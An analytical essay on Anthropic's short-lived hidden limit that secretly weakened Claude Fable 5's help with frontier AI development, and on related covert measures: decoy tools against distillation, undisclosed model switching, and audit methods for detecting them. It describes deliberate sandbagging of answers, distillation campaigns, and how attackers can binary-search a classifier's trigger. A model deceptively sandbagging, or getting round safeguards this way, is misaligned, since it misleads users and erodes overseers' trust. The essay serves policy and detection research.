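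Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

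Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would hold back people developing AI to fight cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Critics also feared that the limit would prevent academics from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher testing how well Fable 5 designs training software might have published the weakened score as the model's real ability. If the fallback were visible, the researcher would at least know which results to exclude.

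Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would instead fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement, in which the company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company warned that the visible replacement would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

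This explanation makes sense, but it doesn't appear in the system card, where Anthropic gave its reasons for restricting this work but not for doing so secretly. The case for the restriction also changed. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards would keep Claude from eroding the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The original worry about developers with weaker safeguards could apply to an American start-up, but the national security argument mostly doesn't. As Anthropic described them, neither version of the safeguard depended on the user's location.

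Making the safeguard visible resolved most of the concerns of some critics. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original policy a serious mistake but praised the speed of the correction. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Lambert had asked at launch why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, which is roughly what it then did. In a June 11 note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he credited the company for the quick change but said it did not fully address the broken trust.

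#### Why the 0.03% estimate didn't reassure people

Mowshowitz reports that many users were confident the true rate was much higher than 0.03%. They had no way to check. Goldman notes that developers had accused Anthropic earlier in the year of quietly making changes that worsened Claude Code, so some were probably already inclined to suspect the company.

A user would have found it hard to judge whether the safeguard had caused a disappointing answer. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are disappointing for ordinary reasons, and every weakened answer is disappointing too. For an average user, with 0.03% of answers weakened, the safeguard would cause about 0.6% of the disappointing ones. In an organisation with 30% of answers weakened, it would cause about 90%. A machine learning researcher who got a bad answer could not tell which of these situations applied, so it was reasonable to suspect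 sabotage, even though the suspicion would usually have been wrong.

### The revised system card and the model's welfare

Anthropic published a revised system card on June 11, with a list of the changes. The revised card describes a visible fallback instead of the hidden limit, and keeps the earlier description only in its discussion of the model's welfare.

Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards, saying it was no longer relevant. The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers. Anthropic was assessing whether the model would do this of its own accord, while planning to weaken the same kind of work deliberately, a tension Mowshowitz notes. A model acting on its own would be disobeying its developer, whereas Anthropic would control the deliberate weakening, but the affected researchers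 would see much the same thing.

Most of what outsiders know about how the hidden limit behaved comes from the welfare section, where Anthropic calls it a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a pattern in which a model struggles back and forth between answers. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's text and, using probes, in its activations. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it.

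It is an open question whether language models can suffer, and apparent distress doesn't prove that they do. But the finding does show that at least the prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning, rather than just shortening its final answer. A user who could read that reasoning might have noticed something was wrong, but Anthropic doesn't normally show it in full.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and asked them in interviews whether the interventions went against their preferences. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns about it. These answers are weak evidence of what the model wants, particularly because Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value.

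### Whether the hidden limit worked

Anthropic has not published a test of how much the limit reduced Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier models. The limit was in force for less than two days, and rival developers could read about it in the news during that time. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore say whether it hindered the companies it targeted.

A proper test would compare Fable 5 with and without the intervention on two sets of tasks. One set would consist of frontier AI development, where performance should fall, and the other of similar but harmless engineering, where it should not. The same data would show how easily a user could discover the limit. To detect a fall in the success rate from $p$ to $q$, a tester needs roughly this many tasks for each version:

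$$n \approx 7.8\,\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it takes about 80 tasks to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%, but about 1,100 to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. A well-funded laboratory could therefore discover a strong limit quite easily, and a limit weak enough to stay hidden wouldn't hinder it much. A real rival would find the comparison harder, because it has no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to use as a baseline. An academic with a few dozen questions would probably miss even a large reduction.

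The announcement alone might have deterred rivals. If they know some answers may be deliberately poor, they have a reason to use another model, even if the intervention barely works. But honest researchers have the same reason. Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field of building models.

The episode is better evidence of how users respond when they learn of a hidden intervention. Prominent researchers objected at once, including some who usually side with Anthropic, and the company gave way in about a day. But the people who complained on social media were not a representative sample of customers. They were also reacting to more than the secrecy, including the restriction on their own profession, Anthropic's commercial interest and the fact that the disclosure was deep in a long document. A hidden limit on help with biological weapons might have provoked much less anger.

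### Other quiet measures against distillation

Anthropic did disclose the June policy, though not each time it acted. Other quiet measures vary in the same two respects.

| Measure | Did the company announce the policy? | Did users get a notice each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's first limit on AI development | Yes, in the system card | No |
| Google's defences against distillation | Yes, without the methods | Google doesn't say |
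| Decoy tools in Claude Code | No, a leak revealed them | No sign of any notice |
| Model switching in ChatGPT, September 2025 | Partly | No, but users could ask |
| Fallback in Codex, February 2026 | Yes, on an undated help page | At first only in a test version |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) made the clearest statement about distillation, describing "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". It also reported that, in the campaign of over 100,000 prompts, the distiller told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

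The statement about degrading student models doesn't necessarily mean that Google degrades the answers people read. Google normally shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which already makes the output less useful for training. Google may also alter answers for suspected distillers, but it hasn't said so.

Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more tentative promise to make its outputs harder to distill. It said it was still developing these measures for the product, the API and the model. It did not say whether a customer it wrongly suspected would find out about them.

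#### Decoy tools in Claude Code

More detail came out by accident at the end of March, when Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone recover its source code. The company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Fortune (2026) reports that the leak exposed the software around the model but not its weights.

alex000kim (2026), a programmer who read the code, found a setting that asks Anthropic's server to add decoy tools to a session. An AI agent works with a list of tools, such as one for searching files and one for running commands, and the list describes what each tool does. The server would add descriptions of tools that don't exist. If a distiller recorded the session and trained on it, the student might learn to call them.

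Neither alex000kim's analysis of the code nor locoremind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026) shows how well the decoys work. The server adds them after the request leaves the user's computer, so a recording made on that computer would contain a decoy only if Claude mentioned or called it. If Claude called decoys, honest users' sessions would contain useless calls too. If Claude always ignored them, they wouldn't affect honest users, but they wouldn't contaminate the distiller's data either.

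The leak also doesn't show how often Anthropic used the decoys. The code used them only when several settings were on, and the one Anthropic controlled remotely was off by default. locoremind says the feature was disabled in the public version, while alex000kim describes it as active in some official command-line sessions. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic had built the decoys and could switch them on without telling users, but not that most customers ever received them.

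The code also contained a measure to shorten the remarks Claude writes between tool calls, like the one in Anthropic's August risk report. A cryptographic signature let the server restore the full remarks on the next turn, so Claude could continue from them while the user saw only the short version. In March, this ran only for Anthropic's own staff, and according to a comment in the code, the company was still measuring its effect on speed and capacity. The measure went from an unannounced experiment to a published policy within months.

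### Undisclosed model switching

Switching models without notice is simpler than weakening a model's answers, and OpenAI has done it for reasons unrelated to distillation. In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that another model was answering some of their messages. They identified it as a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", The Decoder reports. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that it would route conversations to a different model when a user showed signs of "acute distress".

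Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement on September 28 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics", which is a much broader category than acute distress. The system decided message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

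This discloses more than the first version of Fable 5's limit did, because a user who asked would get an answer. But users would only ask if they already suspected something. The switch could also last for a single message, so the model that answered the question might not be the one that wrote the puzzling reply.

The switch was not necessarily a downgrade either, since a reasoning model may handle a conversation about grief or self-harm better than the model the user had chosen. Many subscribers still objected because they wanted the model they had selected and were paying for. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the switching off, and quotes one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". As with Fable 5, the complaint was about both secrecy and the loss of choice.

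A case in February 2026 is closer to the misuse safeguards on Fable 5. A subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the post *Ask HN* (2026).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same practice as the user's log, which would be weak evidence by itself. It explains that automated systems may mistake legitimate work for risky cybersecurity activity and reroute it to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote that page, only a test version of Codex showed a message when this happened, and the company promised to add the message to its other versions within days. For a time, most users could read about the policy but got no message when it applied to them.

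The Codex user could confirm the suspicion because the log showed which model had answered. The same check would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden limit, because the same model still handled the request. Model switching therefore works better than steering for a company that wants outsiders to be able to check its safeguards, even if the company forgets to display a notice.

OpenAI has since made these interventions visible. For some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI shows a message saying that the request needs extra safety checks, which may take time. The user can wait or retry with a faster model, which the message says may be less capable.

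## The arguments for and against telling the user

When a provider tells users that a safeguard has acted on their request, it also tells attackers. This is the main argument for secrecy in any area, and it is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding Fable 5's first limit on AI development.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose an attacker's prompt contains 1,000 sentences, and one of them triggers the classifier. The attacker deletes half the sentences and sends the rest. If the model refuses again, the trigger is still in the prompt; if it answers, the trigger was in the deleted half. Each request halves the number of sentences left to check, so ten requests are enough to find the trigger ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). If the provider silently weakens its answers instead, the attacker has to judge at every step whether the answer was weakened. One poor answer is weak evidence of this, because models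 sometimes give poor answers anyway.

Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, had the same problem with bots that copy web pages to train AI models. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a bot can alert its operator, who then changes approach. Cloudflare instead wastes suspected bots' time by leading them into a maze of AI-generated pages that are accurate but unrelated to the site.

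The comparison makes hidden degradation look better than it is. Human visitors can't see the links that lead into Cloudflare's maze, so a person mistaken for a bot loses almost nothing. A hidden limit on a language model degrades an answer that the person asked for and may rely on. Cloudflare also concedes that bots now look for hidden links, so attackers may discover a hidden defence.

Secretly weakening an answer achieves least when an attacker can easily check it. Someone who wants a browser exploit can run it on their own computer and see within seconds whether it works. If a weakened exploit fails, they learn nearly as much as they would from a refusal.

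The case for secrecy is stronger for distillation than for cyber or biological misuse. A distiller who gets a refusal can drop it from the training data and try another account, but one who doesn't know about the intervention may keep paying for poorer data and then train on it. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, has argued that distillation is the area where hidden interventions are easiest to justify.

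Anthropic made its distillation safeguard visible from the start but hid the one for AI development. The statement that Willison (2026) reproduces explains why Anthropic hid the latter, but not why the same reasoning didn't apply to distillation. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he found the mixture confusing and that a single approach for every area would have been easier to support.

Anthropic's other argument was that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so flag fewer harmless requests. Let $f_h$ and $f_v$ be the rates at which a hidden and a visible safeguard flag legitimate requests, and let $c_h$ and $c_v$ be what each mistake costs the user. The hidden safeguard does legitimate users less harm only if

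$$f_h\,c_h < f_v\,c_v$$

If a visible safeguard makes ten times as many mistakes as a hidden one, the hidden one is better as long as an unnoticed weak answer does less than ten times as much harm as a noticed fallback. That is probably true for a casual question. But an engineer who could have worked around a noticed fallback in five minutes might instead spend a 40-hour week building on a bad design, which wastes 480 times as much time.

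### How many tasks it takes to notice

An illustrative calculation shows who could discover a hidden limit. Suppose it lowers a model's success rate on some kind of task from 80% to 72%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the sample-size formula used earlier for Fable 5's limit. With the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection, a tester needs about 440 tasks in each group, one with the limit and one without:

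$$n \approx 7.8\times\frac{0.80\times 0.20 + 0.72\times 0.28}{(0.80-0.72)^2} \approx 440$$

A large distiller can do this easily. The two groups total 880 graded tasks, about 0.03% of the 3.4 million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI. A company that trains models also has software for grading answers. A single user who graded ten tasks every working day would need about four months to finish.

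Most single users have no comparison group either, but a distiller with many accounts can send the same tasks to accounts it thinks the provider suspects and to others it thinks the provider doesn't. Miller points out that using the same tasks in both groups reduces the number of tasks needed, since the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. If the two sets of scores had a 0.5 correlation, about 220 tasks would be enough.

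A hidden limit is also easier to detect if the tester knows which tasks it covers. If only a tenth of a user's tasks fall under the limit, the overall success rate drops from 80% to 79.2%, and the tester needs about 40,000 tasks in each group to detect the difference. So an honest user who doesn't know what the limit covers has almost no chance of finding it.

Secrecy would work better against distillers if the provider weakened only some accounts, because a distiller would then have to test each account to find the weakened ones. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, the average account made only about 700 exchanges, so testing each account with 440 tasks would use up most of its traffic. The distiller could still use the answers as training data, though. It could also clean all of its data without knowing which accounts were weakened, and in experiments cleaning often undid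 much of the damage.

### What a legitimate user can do about it

Shyamal Anadkat, an AI engineer who has worked at OpenAI, objected to hidden degradation, arguing that a refusal at least lets an innocent user try another model or ask a colleague. A user who gets a weakened answer without being told has no reason to do either.

A defender of secrecy could correctly point out that a refusal also sends attackers elsewhere. But distillers already test for hidden countermeasures and most honest users don't, so the longer a hidden intervention runs, the more its harm is likely to fall on people who never suspected it.

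How much this matters depends on how sure the provider is. Let $a$ be the share of flagged requests that come from attackers. Let $B$ be the extra harm that the provider prevents by keeping an attacker in the dark, and $C$ the extra loss to a legitimate user it keeps in the dark. Hiding does more good than harm only if

$$a\,B > (1-a)\,C \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If half the flagged requests are legitimate, as is roughly the case when a fairly accurate classifier looks for rare attacks, secrecy is worthwhile only if $B$ exceeds $C$. If nine in ten are legitimate, $B$ must be more than nine times as large as $C$. But if a provider has linked a hundred accounts through their payments and timing and is 99% sure that a distiller runs them, secrecy can be worthwhile even if $C$ is many times larger than $B$. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger when the evidence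 concerns a group of accounts than when a classifier has flagged a single request.

The formula leaves out users whom the provider never flags but who start to doubt the answers they get. They far outnumber the flagged users, and each disappointing answer can renew their doubt. This is the main reason even a narrow hidden limit can do widespread damage.

### Research and evaluations

Before Understanding AI reported the worry about benchmarks, computer scientists had studied a related problem, in which a provider sells access to one model and quietly runs a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, argue that undisclosed substitution hinders reproducible research and invalidates benchmarks, even when the reason is harmless, such as heavy traffic. Undisclosed substitution for safety reasons would invalidate benchmarks too.

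Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks in a 1,000-task benchmark, but a hidden limit cuts its success rate to 40% on a tenth of them. A researcher measures about 76%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and concludes that the true figure is very unlikely to reach 80%. Running more tasks makes the problem worse because it narrows the margin around the wrong number.

*AEX* (2026), a proposal for certifying models' responses, cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services, all claiming to be compatible with the official ones, used in 187 papers. Results from those papers aren't necessarily wrong, but readers can't be sure which model produced them. Hidden limits would extend this doubt to results from official services.

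A provider could exempt known researchers from the limit, but they would then measure the model's full ability, not what the public gets. Independent tests are also most informative when the provider doesn't know about them. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Whether published descriptions still hold

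Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution. According to *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could.

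A hidden limit produces the behaviour that the constitution forbids without changing Claude's training, because the company applies the limit during inference, when the trained model is answering users. Forethought therefore wants developers to take guarantees about inference as seriously as the documents that guide training.

The essay is mainly about other uses of the same methods. A provider could use a classifier to detect politically sensitive questions and make a normally impartial model favour a government or a company. It could quickly apply or remove this change for one political party's supporters or for a single person. Governments have pressed social media companies to promote or hide certain speech, and could put similar pressure on AI companies.

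One argument against telling the user is that providers already shape every answer in ways users can't see, through training and hidden instructions. But when a change applies to everyone, any tester can learn something about the model everyone uses. If a change applies to one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of 1,000 testers with randomly chosen accounts will receive it.

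Lambert goes further in Interconnects, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". As a possible next step, he imagines a model that silently manipulates a workplace it considers unsafe, though he acknowledges that Anthropic did nothing like this. Weakening distillers' data does not bring a company much closer to political manipulation, since the purposes are so different. His argument better supports rules that cover all hidden interventions, because outsiders would struggle to tell a defensible one from an abusive one.

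### Which response suits which risk

The three areas differ enough that the same response is unlikely to be best for all of them.

| | Distillation | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one answer | Almost none | Serious if it is a working exploit | Usually limited, but potentially catastrophic if it supplies a missing step |
| Answers an attacker needs | Thousands or more | Sometimes one, often a long session | Usually many, though a few may be decisive |
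| Is a weaker model's answer safe? | Mostly, since anyone can buy the same answers | Much safer for exploit writing, little different for known flaws | Probably for general biology, not for weapons |
| Cost of a false positive | Small for a fallback, large for spoiled data or a ban | A defender may miss a flaw | Lost research, or a failed experiment if the answer is secretly worse |

In cybersecurity, the provider should tell the user when a safeguard has weakened an answer. Attackers can test whether an exploit works, so they learn little from a notice. A defender who asks whether some code is safe and gets a secretly weakened answer may leave a flaw in place. Openly switching to a weaker model suits dual-use work, provided that model is less capable at the task. For ransomware and other clearly malicious requests, refusal is better because there is little legitimate use to preserve.

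Whether to tell the user is a harder question in biology. An attacker can't quickly check a laboratory procedure, so a subtly wrong answer could waste months of work. According to Anthropic's system card, experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons found that it gave invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, and they could tell the difference only by redoing the calculations. This suggests that hidden degradation would be unusually hard to detect in biology. But a vaccine researcher would be no better at detecting it than an attacker, and might base an experiment on the degraded answer.

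A weakened answer about a weapon may also still contain something useful, which a refusal would not. Every model should therefore refuse plain requests for weapons. Broader biology questions should go to a fallback model, with the user told of the switch, and vetted scientists should have trusted access. Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone through the long series of steps that a biological attack requires, rather than whether a single answer is dangerous. By that standard, it is uncertain how capable the fallback model can safely be, because answers that look harmless individually could together help someone carry out an attack.

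With distillation, the provider can keep answering because no single answer does much harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains. It therefore makes sense to limit the total by acting on linked accounts. It also makes sense to show all users summaries instead of reasoning traces, although experiments suggest that a distiller can recover much of what the summaries leave out.

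Secretly degrading a suspected distiller's answers is defensible only when the evidence is very strong and covers a whole group of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation attacks don't typically put average users at risk, and that the risk falls mainly on developers. If Google secretly degraded a customer's answers by mistake, the customer would therefore be getting worse answers mostly for Google's protection, though the public also has an interest in keeping unsafeguarded models from spreading.

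It is also unclear whether hiding the defences from users would achieve much. Google hasn't said how much its defences weaken student models. If a distiller's ordinary data cleaning removes most of the damage, the provider gives up its customers' trust for little benefit. If a future method still works after cleaning and further training, Hammond's argument will be considerably stronger.

### Between full notice and none

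A provider can announce a policy without telling users when it applies. People can then debate the policy, and researchers know which results to doubt. In the illustrative calculation, knowing the restricted subject cuts the number of tasks needed from about 40,000 to 440 in each group. But users can't tell from the announcement whether a particular answer is worse.

The announcement also has to be easy to find. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only in certain conditions, and to describe disclosed ones prominently. A description on page 13 of a 319-page system card would not qualify. Employees could then report violations of the pledge, as they might report a breach of a model's published principles. Forethought admits that the pledge would be rather weak protection until outsiders can verify it.

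When Anthropic reversed its policy, it told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why," as Willison records. This general principle is close to the proposed pledge, but Anthropic's specific promise covered only the safeguard on frontier AI development.

#### Delayed notice and appeals

The developer could also tell users a month later. A researcher could still withdraw a weakened result before publishing it, but an attacker would have to wait a month for feedback on each attempt, so one who needed ten attempts to find the sentence that triggered the safeguard would take ten months.

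However, the attacker can send all ten tests at once. The attacker gives each sentence a different ten-digit binary number, then includes in the first prompt only the sentences whose first digit is 1, in the second only those whose second digit is 1, and so on. When the notices arrive, the pattern of flagged prompts gives the offending sentence's number. The delay then slows the attacker by one month instead of ten. A month may still be worthwhile, since it gives the provider time to retrain its classifier or ban the account, but a delayed notice is of little use to an engineer who needed the answer that week.

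Appeals help only users who know that a safeguard has affected them. A provider could let any customer ask whether it had altered their answers, but attackers would ask too. It could require customers to verify their identity first, which would make attacks slower and riskier but exclude people who are unwilling or unable to provide documents. Visible fallback avoids this problem because the notice can tell users how to appeal or apply for trusted access.

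#### Outside audits

An independent auditor could be given access to the classifier and the intervention, which the public can't see. The auditor could then run the same tasks with the safeguard on and off, and publish how often it acts, how many legitimate users it affects and how much it weakens their answers. Attackers would learn the scale of the safeguard from these figures, but not how to avoid it.

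The auditor should also check real traffic, in case the provider behaves differently during a test. If an intervention affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected request. Thirty days of stored conversations would be enough for such a sample, though someone would have to protect customers' privacy.

The auditor can check a sampled answer by running the request again on a trusted copy of the model, but the same input doesn't reliably produce the same output. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always chose the most likely next token. Tiny numerical differences can change one token, which then changes the rest of the output. *DiFR* instead checks whether the recorded tokens fit a tightly specified way of running the model, allowing for some numerical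 noise. This adds no work for the provider when it answers the user, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

Outsiders can sometimes check a service without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a service is replacing some of a model's answers with a cheaper model's. It looks for responses that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in API charges. In one of the other three settings, it detected nothing.

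*API-TAIL* also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can check companies that host open models but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A slightly weakened version of the same model may also be harder to spot than a different model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models from versions compressed to run more cheaply, and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

#### Proof of which model answered

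The most ambitious proposals would give users technical evidence with each answer. The simplest such evidence is a signed receipt. The protocol in *AEX* links a particular request to a particular response, so that any change to either can be detected. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a receipt is a statement by the party the user wants to check. A receipt would still have some value if the provider also signed a promise that it had not weakened the answer, because a leak that contradicted the promise would show that the provider had lied.

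A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running, provides stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% when a small model served 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to inspect the certified software, including any code for hidden interventions. An auditor could do this privately, and the chip could then certify that every answer came from the approved version.

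Song aims to remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its weights, hidden instructions and method of choosing words without revealing them. After each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that it holds a record of a computation that mostly fits the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds in one of Song's tests, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The default settings also tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation to produce.

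Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and it should do that well. It is less suited to detecting the methods Anthropic named in June. A steering vector saves no computation and may change only a few of the model's operations, so it could pass the check at the default settings. A fine-tuned addition that affected most layers would be more likely to fail. A provider could also commit in advance to a rule that adds a hidden instruction to certain requests, and the proof would show only that the provider had followed that rule.

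The first version doesn't cover external classifiers either, unless the provider makes a separate commitment for them. A user could therefore have sound evidence that the advertised model wrote an answer and still not know whether a classifier had flagged the request.
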